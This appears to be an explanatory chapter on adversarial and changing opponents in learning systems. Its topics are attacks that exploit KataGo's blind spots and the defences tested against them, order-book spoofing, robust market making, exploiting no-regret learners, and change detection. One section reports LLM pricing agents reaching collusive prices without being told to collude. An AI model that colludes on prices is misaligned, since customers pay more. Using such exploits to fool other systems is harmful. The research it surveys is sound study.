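Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points and try to surround territory. A group of connected stones is removed when the opponent has filled every empty point next to it. KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a neural network with search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search examines the positions those moves could lead to. Users choose how many "visits" the search makes before each move, and more visits mean stronger play.

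Wang and colleagues allowed their attackers only legal moves. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. They started from random play and trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and finally against versions with more search. When planning a move, they used KataGo's network to predict its replies.

One attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against the Go program KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 graphics chip, or 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker secured a corner and left stray stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed, then the attacker passed, which ended the game. Under the computer rules KataGo was set to use, its area didn't count because it contained the stray stones.

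A ban on early passing stopped this attack in all 1,000 test games. The ban also weakened KataGo slightly, since the version with it won only 456 of 1,000 games against the version without it when neither used search. Wang and colleagues then trained another attacker against the protected version. The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo's network usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture.

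With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the ring attack won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games at that setting. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo made ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps, but it takes a lot of computation to make up for a network that misjudges the position, because the search relies on the same network to choose and evaluate moves.

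These win rates give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, both average 0 in equilibrium. A win rate of 97.3 per cent therefore means an exploitability of at least $0.973 - 0.027 = 0.946$, out of a maximum of 1. The attacker still loses to human amateurs, even though KataGo beats every human, because the attacker's method relies entirely on one mistake that KataGo makes and amateurs don't.

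The attack took 2,223 GPU-days of computing, or about six years on a single GPU. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and a later estimate was 10 per cent.

The same attacker also won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people used the attack against several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. An attack developed on an accessible program can therefore work against programs the opponent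 can't inspect.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a new network that made only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

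Something similar can happen in rock-paper-scissors. If the player who favours rock responds to the paper attack by playing scissors whenever they would have played paper, an opponent who always plays paper only breaks even. But an opponent who always plays rock wins half the rounds and loses none, so the player's exploitability doubles to 0.5.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. The second was a nine-round arms race in which the victim learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new victim. In each round, 18 per cent of the victim's training games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods,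 with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

The table compares their results with earlier ones. The attackers made 600 visits per move. The compute column gives each attacker's total training compute, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the victim's.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Attack | Attacker's compute | Attacker's win rate |
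|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | Original ring attack | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | Gift attack | 6% | 91% |
| Same network | 4,096 | Retrained ring attack | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | Retrained ring attack | 9% | 75% |
| Same network | 65,536 | Same attacker | 9% | 56% |
| Victim after nine rounds | 4,096 | Final attacker of the series | 26% | 59% |
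| Same network | 65,536 | Same attacker | 26% | 42% |
| Same network | 512 | Separately trained ring attack | 5% | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Retrained ring attack | 467% | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The other attacks in the table all use rings, which differ in size and in the stones inside them, but these differences hardly matter to a human. In the ring attacks that Tseng and colleagues illustrate, an amateur could win by capturing the attacker's stones inside the ring first.

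The 467 per cent figure for the vision transformer is high because the victim had received only 563 GPU-days of training and most of the attacker's total went into the original ring attack. Adapting that attack to the transformer took about 410 GPU-days. Even without this adaptation, the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, beat the transformer in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, and they suspect self-play.

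The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the victim beat nearly all the attackers it had trained against when it had at least 16 visits. The separately trained attacker won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. However, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to beat them, which limits how many rounds a developer can run.

This training also made the victim weaker in normal play. The undefended network it started from beat it in 66 per cent of games when both used 4,096 visits. KataGo's developers used far fewer attack positions to preserve its normal strength.

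The drop from 97 per cent to zero and the rise back to 47 show that tests against old attackers are a poor measure of a defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) found a related problem with attackers that interfere with a single agent instead of playing against it. The researchers trained six defences and ran 432 versions of one attack against them, each with different training settings. The most damaging settings overlapped little between defences, so each defence has to be tested with an attacker tuned to it.

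Other training methods may do better than self-play. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that aim directly at an equilibrium, which have worked in poker and the board game Stratego. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning while under attack, although an opponent may then exploit the learning process.

### Does the weakness persist?

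In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says the program now correctly judges most of the ring-attack positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved. A group in Go is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, and a rule of thumb about the neighbouring stones usually shows whether an eye is genuine. The rule fails for groups that form a ring. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network applies what it has learned from ordinary groups. Extra examples help, but rings can combine with so many other features of a fight that some combinations will always be missing from the training data.

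Changing the network's design has had mixed results. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers. They played 720 games against the original attacker from openings with a ring already on the board. The attack succeeded 24 per cent of the time against the network with alternating layers and 70 per cent against a purely convolutional one. Both networks had learned from human games instead of self-play, and neither was tested against an attacker trained specifically against it.

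KataGo itself has since moved to transformer networks. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but it doesn't report any test against an attacker. Nate Morse, a Go teacher Lantz interviewed in 2026, says that the familiar ring attack no longer works on current versions and that many other weaknesses probably exist. This is plausible given the history, but finding out how much a current network can lose would require training a new attacker.

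An opponent can also benefit from knowing a fixed policy without finding a blunder. In a 2026 match, Shin Jinseo, the world's top Go player, started with two extra stones and won two of three games against KataGo. In one of his wins, KataGo entered a very complicated opening sequence. Morse says Shin played it perfectly because he had memorized KataGo's own answers beforehand.

### Feeding a trading algorithm false signals

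A trading algorithm's opponents can influence what it observes as well as the prices it gets. An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell that are waiting for a match. Many algorithms use it to predict price movements, because a surplus of buyers often comes before a rise. One simple signal is the imbalance between the number of shares wanted, $B$, and the number offered, $S$:

$$\text{imbalance} = \frac{B - S}{B + S}$$

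Suppose buyers want 600 shares and sellers offer 400, so the imbalance is 0.2. A manipulator who wants to sell places orders to buy another 1,000 shares, slightly below the current price so that they are unlikely to go through. The imbalance rises to $1{,}200/2{,}000 = 0.6$. An algorithm that learned from data without false orders predicts that the price will rise and buys. The manipulator sells to it at a better price than before and cancels the false orders. This practice, called spoofing, is illegal in many markets, including U.S. futures markets.

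The algorithm may have learned a real relationship. In its training data, buyers placed most of those orders because they wanted the shares. The manipulator places orders that look the same but doesn't intend to buy, much as KataGo's attackers set up shapes for which a usually reliable judgement fails. Unlike KataGo's attackers, the manipulator runs the risk that someone will accept the false orders before they are cancelled.

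An algorithm could ignore the order book to avoid being misled by spoofing, but it would lose a signal that is useful in ordinary conditions. Suppose using the signal earns 1 cent per trade in an honest market and loses 5 cents per trade when someone is spoofing. Using it is profitable as long as fewer than one trade in six meets a spoofer, since five honest trades earn the 5 cents that one spoofed trade loses. But past data can't establish that this share will stay low, because manipulators who discover that an algorithm relies on the signal have a reason to spoof more often.

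Attacking a trading algorithm is harder in some ways than attacking KataGo. The Go attackers could query the victim's network freely and practise against it without losing money. A trader usually sees only orders, often without knowing who placed them, and loses money on failed experiments. But the ring attack also worked on programs its inventors couldn't inspect, so a trader might practise on a similar algorithm first.

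### Market makers trained against an adversary

A market maker continuously offers to buy an asset at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference when it completes both trades. Its main risk is holding a lot of the asset when the price falls, or owing a lot of it when the price rises. The table shows an invented market maker's profit with two kinds of quotes.

| Quotes | Profit in a calm market | Profit when prices trend against it |
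|---|---|---|
| Narrow: small gap, many trades | 10 | −10 |
| Wide: large gap, few trades | 4 | 2 |

A market maker trained only in calm conditions will learn to quote narrow spreads. If an adversary chooses the conditions, it will always choose a trending market, so the market maker will learn to quote wide spreads. Wide spreads cost 6 in a calm market, but they are worth it on average if trends occur more than a third of the time.

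Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, turned a standard mathematical model of market making into a game in which an adversary chooses market conditions and gains whatever the market maker loses. The adversary stands in for other traders who want to profit at the market maker's expense. The market maker trained against this adversary learned to avoid risk without an explicit penalty for taking it.

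Spooner and Savani found that this protection caused no overall loss of performance. Their market maker did better on a set of standard measures than two conventionally trained ones, even in tests without an adversary. This doesn't contradict the table above, because the conventional agents may not have found the best policy for ordinary conditions either. The result is also only loosely comparable with those for KataGo's defences, because KataGo was already extremely good at ordinary play and so had more room to get worse at it.

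Their adversary can choose unfavourable conditions without paying to create them, whereas a real trader has to buy or sell to move a price. But it can use only what the model contains, so if the model has no order book, the training can't teach the market maker to recognize false orders. The training may also help when conditions turn bad by chance.

Later work has given both sides more options. *Robust Market Making* (2025) lets the market maker refuse to quote at all. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) adds orders that arrive in clusters and trades that move the price. It measures robustness by the average result in the worst tenth of cases. It also checks that a better result doesn't come from ending with a larger bet on the direction of prices, since a market maker could otherwise look robust just by betting on the direction they happened to take in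 the tests.

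## What changes when the counterparties learn too?

KataGo's attackers trained against a fixed program, but bidders, sellers and traders often face rivals who are revising their own policies. This makes the environment non-stationary, so the best response keeps changing even when the rules and the customers stay the same.

### Two learners who chase each other

*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) illustrates the problem with a penalty kick. The kicker and the goalkeeper each choose left or right. The goalkeeper gets 1 for a save and −1 for a goal, and the kicker gets the opposite. Game theorists call this matching pennies, and in equilibrium both players choose each side half the time. Suppose instead that the goalkeeper dives where the last kick went, and the kicker shoots away from the last dive.

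| Kick | Kicker | Goalkeeper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Left | Save |
| 2 | Right | Left | Goal |
| 3 | Right | Right | Save |
| 4 | Left | Right | Goal |
| 5 | Left | Left | Save |

The fifth kick repeats the first, and the cycle continues indefinitely. In each cycle of four kicks, both players choose each side twice and win twice, so their average play matches the equilibrium, but their current play never settles. Many theorems about learning in games guarantee only that average play converges. That is enough for someone computing an equilibrium, who can save the average and use it later, but it doesn't help a goalkeeper whose next dive is predictable.

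A kicker who worked out this goalkeeper's rule would alternate sides and score every time. Always diving left would have saved half of those kicks, so the goalkeeper's regret grows steadily. A no-regret learner avoids this by changing its behaviour more gradually. One common method, multiplicative weights, chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\eta S}$, where $S$ is the total the action would have earned so far and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

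Even a goalkeeper who uses multiplicative weights can be exploited. At $\eta = 0.1$, he starts with equal chances of diving left or right, and after one kick to the left he dives left with probability 0.55. A kick to the right then earns the kicker 0.10 on average and makes his chances equal again, so she can repeat the pair of kicks and average 0.05 per kick. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ counts the kicks, alternating play can still gain roughly $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ kicks. Under their conditions, this holds even if the goalkeeper's records contain errors that the kicker never sees. However, her gain per kick shrinks towards zero, because she wins only what he loses, and his low regret limits his losses.

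Average and current play can also differ in a market. *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (2026) studies two market makers whose internal regret shrinks toward zero. Internal regret is what a learner would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it chose the first. The market makers' average play keeps market prices close to the range of equilibrium prices, but the proof doesn't exclude occasional prices far from equilibrium.

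### Selling to a buyer who follows averages

Trade isn't a zero-sum game, so a buyer's low regret doesn't limit a seller's gains to a comparable degree. Suppose an item is worth 1 to a buyer, who buys whenever buying has earned more on average than not buying. The seller gives the item away for 50 rounds and then charges 2 for another 50. The buyer gains 50 in the free rounds and then loses 1 per round. Its total from buying stays positive until the last round, so it keeps buying and ends with a net gain of zero.

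The buyer's regret is zero, because always buying and never buying would also have earned zero. Stopping after round 50 would have earned 50, but static regret compares the buyer only with fixed choices. The seller collects 100, the full value of the hundred items.

A seller who knew the item's value could have collected almost as much by charging slightly less than 1 in every round. The scheme gains more when the value is private. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the buyer's value is drawn at random each round. In half of the rounds, on average, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer, and in the rest it is equally likely to be worth 1/2 or 1. The best fixed price earns 1/4 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

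Now suppose the item is free for 600 rounds and then costs 1. The buyer keeps a separate average for each value:

- When its value is 1/4, it gains 1/4 in each free round and loses 3/4 in each paid round, so it stops buying at round 800.
- When its value is 1/2, its gains and losses per round are equal, and it buys until the end.
- When its value is 1, buying never loses money.

The seller earns 200 between rounds 601 and 800, when the buyer always buys, and another 200 after that, when it buys half the time, for a total of 400 instead of 300. Braverman and colleagues prove that with a more elaborate schedule, the seller can take almost all of the 600 that the items are worth to the buyer. This works against any mean-based learner, meaning one that rarely chooses an action whose past average is clearly worse than another's. Many standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative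 weights.

The scheme works only if the buyer will bid above its value, since the seller can't charge more than the bid. A buyer that never overbids is safer but still exploitable. In the same example, the seller can earn 350 by demanding at least 1/2 for the first 400 rounds and at least 1/4 afterwards.

Braverman and colleagues also found a learning rule that removes the seller's advantage. In the example, the buyer with value 1/2 would have done better to act as it did at value 1/4 and stop at round 800, which would have preserved two thirds of its profit from the free rounds. The new rule therefore also tracks what the buyer would have earned at each value by acting as if its value were lower. A buyer with no regret about these alternatives would have gained nothing by understating its value, which is the same condition an honest auction has to satisfy. This condition limits the seller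 to the revenue from the best fixed price, plus an amount that becomes negligible per round.

A learner can protect itself by comparing its choices with more alternatives. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that against a learner with no swap regret (a strong form of internal regret), an opponent can do no better than commit to one strategy and let the learner respond. Learners that compare their choices only with fixed actions may lose more. This matters for advertising because Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most bidders on Bing behaved much like no-regret learners.

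### Lying to one's own agent

A learning agent's own user may also gain from misleading it. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, consider repeated second-price auctions in which two users tell their agents what a slot is worth. The slot is worth 0.4 to one user and 0.5 to the other. If both tell the truth, the user with the lower value always loses. If that user reports a value of 1 instead, their agent learns to bid above 0.5 and wins almost every auction.

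The other agent now loses the auction with any bid up to 0.5, so it has no reason to prefer one of those bids over another. Its bids spread out below 0.5, and the price in the simulation averages about 0.27. The user who lied therefore makes about 0.13 per auction. Users can thus gain by lying to their learning agents even in a second-price auction, which is meant to make honesty the best policy. In first-price auctions between two mean-based learners, lying doesn't help if the bids settle, because the winner then pays roughly the other's value.

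### How learning sellers keep prices high

Learners may also settle into behaviour that benefits them at their customers' expense. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market where the cheaper seller attracts more customers, but not all of them. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) reports that the programs typically captured about 70 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competing sellers. The programs couldn't communicate, but they had learned to respond to a price cut by lowering their own prices and then gradually returning to high ones.

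*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a version with four sellers, in which keeping prices high can be more profitable than undercutting. If all four charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 per period. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 while the others hold theirs. If everyone then competes, each earns only 0.08. At a discount factor of 0.9, holding the high price is worth 2.0 in total, while one period of undercutting followed by permanent competition is worth $0.34 + 9 \times 0.08 = 1.06$. At a discount factor of 0.5, undercutting is slightly better, at 0.42 against 0.40.

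A program can learn this kind of restraint if it takes future profit into account and bases its prices on past prices. Nisan and Zerah prove that a broad class of less far-sighted learners can't. These "domination-avoiding" learners almost never choose an action that would have earned less than some other action in nearly every past round. The class includes multiplicative weights and every algorithm with no internal regret. When two of these learners compete in this market, they end up charging close to the competitive price almost all the time.

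Ordinary no-regret learning doesn't rule out collusion. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example of two bidders in a first-price auction who each value an item at 1. The bidders follow a schedule in which they always make the same bid, spending equal time at 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. They split ties, so each makes an average profit of about 0.271. A fixed bid just above 0.46 would win half the auctions at a profit of nearly 0.54 each, or less than 0.27 on average overall, and no other fixed bid would beat the schedule. Neither bidder therefore has any regret, yet the average price is 0.46 instead of nearly 1. The example is artificial, because the schedule has to be built into the algorithms from the start.

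In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) found low prices with simpler programs that had no memory of individual past bids. Two Q-learners competed for an item worth 1 to each of them. After a million auctions, their bids averaged 0.24 under first-price rules but were competitive under second-price rules. The difference came mainly from what the winner learned. If both bid 0.20 and one tries 0.50, it pays 0.50 under first-price rules and can later discover that a bid of 0.25 wins for less. Under second-price rules it pays 0.20 whatever its winning bid, so it has no reason to lower its bid again.

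Bids became competitive when the auctioneer told both bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Each program could then update its estimates for every possible bid. Once one program raised its bid to 0.40, the other's estimate for 0.30 fell immediately, and the two no longer returned to 0.30 together. More information helped the seller here, although in other markets information about rivals' prices can help sellers collude. The simulations in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* showed that not every learner suppresses bids in first-price auctions.

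### Collusion with an unfamiliar partner

Calvano and colleagues measured prices between programs that had trained together. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested programs against rivals they had not trained with. During training, their Q-learners captured 70 to 87 per cent of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would earn over competition. The researchers then paired policies from separate training runs, which differed only in their random starting points, and had them compete without further learning. Average profits fell to about the competitive level and stayed there. When the new rival's costs also differed from those of the training partner, the share of extra profit captured fell by 72 per cent on average.

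The policies had learned different ways of punishing a price cut and returning to high prices. Each worked only with the partner it had trained with, much as the coin-collecting agents relied on each other's clockwise movement. When the programs kept learning, they recovered a fairly high level of collusion, but this again took a very long time. The original training had averaged more than two million rounds.

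Giving the programs less information made collusion more durable. When they could see only their own last price, not their rival's, they learned simpler patterns, and their profits were nearly the same with new partners as in training. So high prices survived in markets with higher costs. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should watch for firms coordinating the design of their algorithms before the algorithms interact.

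### Language models that set prices

Language models can set prices without millions of rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pairs of GPT-4 agents competed for 300 periods with instructions to maximize long-run profit, and quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the instructions repeated the importance of profit than when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, though neither version suggested collusion. The main results also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

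The agents' written plans mentioned avoiding price wars, but a model's stated reasons may not drive its choices. To test this, Fish and colleagues rewound their simulations, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran them. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which is good evidence that such plans affect its behaviour.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1. In the table, a "patient" agent is one instructed to have a long time horizon.

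| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and one frozen Q-learner | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
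| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience, data or algorithm weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model led in setting a high price, and the smaller one followed.

Lee's experiment suggests that mixing models from different companies doesn't reliably help customers. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79 per cent of the extra monopoly profit, Gemini sellers 72 per cent and DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent. GPT sellers captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly price. Mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones, although the market with one seller of each kind was. Gemini sellers raised prices the most but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek sellers, who charged slightly less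 and took their customers.

Four sellers were enough to weaken collusion among Keppo and colleagues' agents, but not among Lee's Claude or Gemini agents. How a firm sets up the same model also matters, and an auditor who checked only the model and its instructions would miss this. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw recent prices and chose a new one each period could keep prices high. Agents that revised a range of prices every 25 periods, using a summary of past results, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other.

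### Does this happen in real markets?

Sceptics point out that Q-learning takes a long time to train, loses money while it experiments and is easy for competitors to exploit. Some researchers also argue that programs can appear to collude when they have experimented too little and are stuck at high prices because they never properly tested lower ones. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard algorithms in every combination, and 25 of the 28 markets ended near the competitive price. But markets in which sellers learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and ten million periods to get there, so customers could pay high prices for a long time without any collusion.

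The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. As Lee reports, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose in local markets with two stations after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This is consistent with the programs having learned to avoid competing with each other. However, higher margins alone don't show whether the programs learned this themselves or followed rules someone had written.

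The objection about training time doesn't apply to language models, but the objections about real markets still do. Keppo and colleagues say that firms began using these models for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist. The laboratory markets also have a fixed set of sellers and stable demand, whereas high prices in a real market may attract new competitors. The experiments make it plausible that some firms will get collusive prices without asking for them, but they can't show how common this will be.

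### Anticipating a rival's next update

The kicker and the seller both profited by predicting how a learner would change. A learning agent can make the same prediction about its rivals. Ordinary gradient learning adjusts an agent's parameter $\theta_1$ in the direction that raises its own return $V_1$, while treating the rival's parameter $\theta_2$ as fixed. In 2017 Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, which adds the effect of the agent's behaviour on the rival's next update. With one parameter each, the direction of change becomes

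$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_1} + \eta\, \frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_2}\, \frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial \theta_1\, \partial \theta_2}$$

where $\eta$ is the rival's learning rate. The product on the right multiplies how much the rival's parameter matters to the agent by how much the agent can influence the rival's learning.

A game from Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, shows what this term does. Two firms choose how much to produce, $q_1$ and $q_2$, and sell at a price of $1 - q_1 - q_2$. Each unit costs 1/2 to make. Firm 1's profit is therefore $q_1(1/2 - q_1 - q_2)$. In equilibrium both produce 1/6, and an ordinary learner has no reason to change. A LOLA learner takes into account that if it produces more, its rival will learn to produce less. At the equilibrium, its direction of change is $\eta/6$ instead of zero, so it expands.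 At $\eta = 1/2$, one update takes the rival straight to its best response, and the firms settle as follows:

| Who anticipates the other's learning | Output of firms 1 and 2 | Profit of firms 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/6 and 1/6 | 0.028 and 0.028 |
| Firm 1 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 0.031 and 0.016 |
| Both | 1/5 and 1/5 | 0.020 and 0.020 |

Kolumbus and Nisan get the same results when users understate their costs to ordinary no-regret agents. Each user has a reason to do this, but when both do, each earns less than if both had been honest.

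In other games, anticipation helps everyone. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains in the short run by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Foerster and colleagues found that ordinary learners usually ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA learners usually learned to cooperate as long as the other did. The same ability could help competing sellers collude. LOLA needs to know or estimate the rival's parameters and how the rival learns. A later method, model-free opponent shaping, avoids this by treating the rival's whole course of learning as a longer game and finding by trial and error which behaviour steers that learning well.

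### Exploiting a rival without taking every risk

An agent that expects its rival to change can also limit how far it departs from equilibrium. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling proposed a way to do this for poker in 2007, called the restricted Nash response. It assumes that the rival follows a model of its past behaviour with probability $p$, and otherwise plays whatever would hurt the agent most. If $u(\sigma, m)$ is the agent's average payoff from strategy $\sigma$ against the model $m$, the agent chooses $\sigma$ to maximize

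$$p\,u(\sigma, m) + (1-p)\min_{\tau} u(\sigma, \tau)$$

where $\tau$ ranges over everything the rival could do. At $p = 0$ the agent plays an equilibrium strategy, and at $p = 1$ it trusts the model completely.

The earlier rock-paper-scissors player, who chooses rock half the time, makes the trade-off easy to calculate.

| Trust in the model, $p$ | Best strategy | Average gain if the model is right | Worst average loss |
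|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each option a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper two thirds, rock one third | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The mixed strategy gets two thirds of the possible gain and risks a third of the possible loss. Suppose the rival keeps favouring rock for twenty rounds and then learns to make the most damaging reply. An agent that always plays paper has gained an average of 5 by then, and loses all of it in the next five rounds if it doesn't react. An agent using the mixed strategy has gained only 3.3, but it has ten rounds to notice the change before it loses that gain.

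## How quickly can an agent notice a change and relearn?

In the last example, an agent that always played paper had five rounds to notice its rival's change before it lost everything it had won. Five rounds are rarely enough, because rewards vary by chance even when nothing has changed, and the agent has to wait until bad luck no longer plausibly explains its losses. Then it has to learn what to do instead, often from data that mostly describe the old environment.

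### How long before the alarm

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum test, which keeps a running score of the evidence that an average has shifted. Let $x_t$ be the reward at step $t$, measured in standard deviations above its usual average. To detect a fall of $\delta$ standard deviations, the test updates a score $S_t$ after every reward and raises an alarm once the score reaches a threshold $h$:

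$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} - \delta x_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2\right)$$

At $\delta = 0.5$, a reward one standard deviation below average adds 0.375 to the score, and an average reward subtracts 0.125. The score can't go below zero, so a long run of good rewards can't build up a negative score that would delay a later alarm.

After a fall of $\delta$, the score rises by $\delta^2/2$ per step on average, so it takes about $2h/\delta^2$ steps to reach the alarm threshold $h$. Setting $h = \ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ limits false alarms to at most one per 10,000 steps on average.

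| Fall in average reward (standard deviations) | Steps until the alarm | Total reward lost by then (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 37 |
| 0.1 | 1,840 | 184 |

The agent loses the most reward before the alarm sounds when the fall is smallest. This threshold is cautious. One tuned to give exactly one false alarm per 10,000 steps would shorten the two longer delays to roughly 50 and 600 steps, but the agent would still lose more from the smaller fall. Limiting false alarms to one per million steps lengthens the delays in the table by only half.

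A real agent usually knows neither its old average exactly nor the size of the fall. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, use a test that tries every way of splitting the record into "before" and "after". For a split after $k$ of $n$ rewards, with averages $m_1$ and $m_2$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the evidence for a change is

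$$\frac{k(n-k)}{n}\cdot\frac{(m_1-m_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

With their settings for a run of 50,000 steps, an agent that has 1,000 rewards from before the average reward falls by half a standard deviation needs about 150 more to detect the fall. If it has only 100 from before, its estimate of the old average is too imprecise, and the average evidence never reaches the threshold, however many more rewards it collects. An agent that has just restarted is therefore less able to detect the next change.

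These calculations also assume that rewards are independent of one another. Trading profits often come in runs, and a detector that doesn't account for this will raise more false alarms than its threshold was set to allow.

### Changes that leave no trace

An agent can't detect a change that doesn't affect what it observes, however long it waits. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* states that this happens exactly when every possible sequence of observations under the current policy has the same probability before and after the change. Any test then raises an alarm equally often whether or not the change has occurred. The bidder who kept bidding 5 when a bid of 8 would have won could have detected the change only by sometimes bidding more.

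The experiments use simulated robots with one weakened motor. The current task hardly uses that motor, but the next task, which the agent doesn't yet know, may depend on it. The agent sends short test movements to individual motors, compares each response with predictions for a healthy and a weakened motor, and updates the probability that each motor is weakened. It picks the next test by how much that test should reduce the expected loss per unit of cost. Finally, it estimates how much strength the weakened motor has left, scales up its commands to compensate, and decides for each possible task whether to go ahead or use a safe fallback.

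| Simulated robot | Faults detected with random tests | Faults detected with chosen tests |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 99% | 99.5% |
| Hopper | 88% | 98.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 8.5% | 75% |
| Walker2d | 30.5% | 73.5% |
| Ant | 8.5% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 3.5% | 16.5% |

Some rival ways of choosing tests detected slightly more faults on Walker2d and the humanoid. The misses mattered little on the humanoid, where returns differed by only about 0.1 per cent between methods. In separate tests with a two-legged walker and a racing car, the method also lost its advantage over simpler ones when faults were mild (the faulty part kept 70 per cent of its strength), because the responses were barely distinguishable from noise.

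These robots have an advantage over a bidder because they can compare a motor with a reliable prediction of how a healthy one behaves, and at most one motor is faulty. A bidder who wins once with a higher bid learns much less about its rivals.

### How much old data to keep

If conditions drift continuously, old data become less useful gradually, so the agent has to choose how many recent steps to use. Suppose it estimates its average reward from the last $W$ steps, and single rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The error from chance is about $1/\sqrt{W}$. The data are $W/2$ steps old on average, so if the true average moves by 0.0002 per step, the drift adds an error of $0.0001\,W$.

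| Window $W$ | Error from chance | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.141 | 0.005 | 0.146 |
| 292 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.200 | 0.222 |

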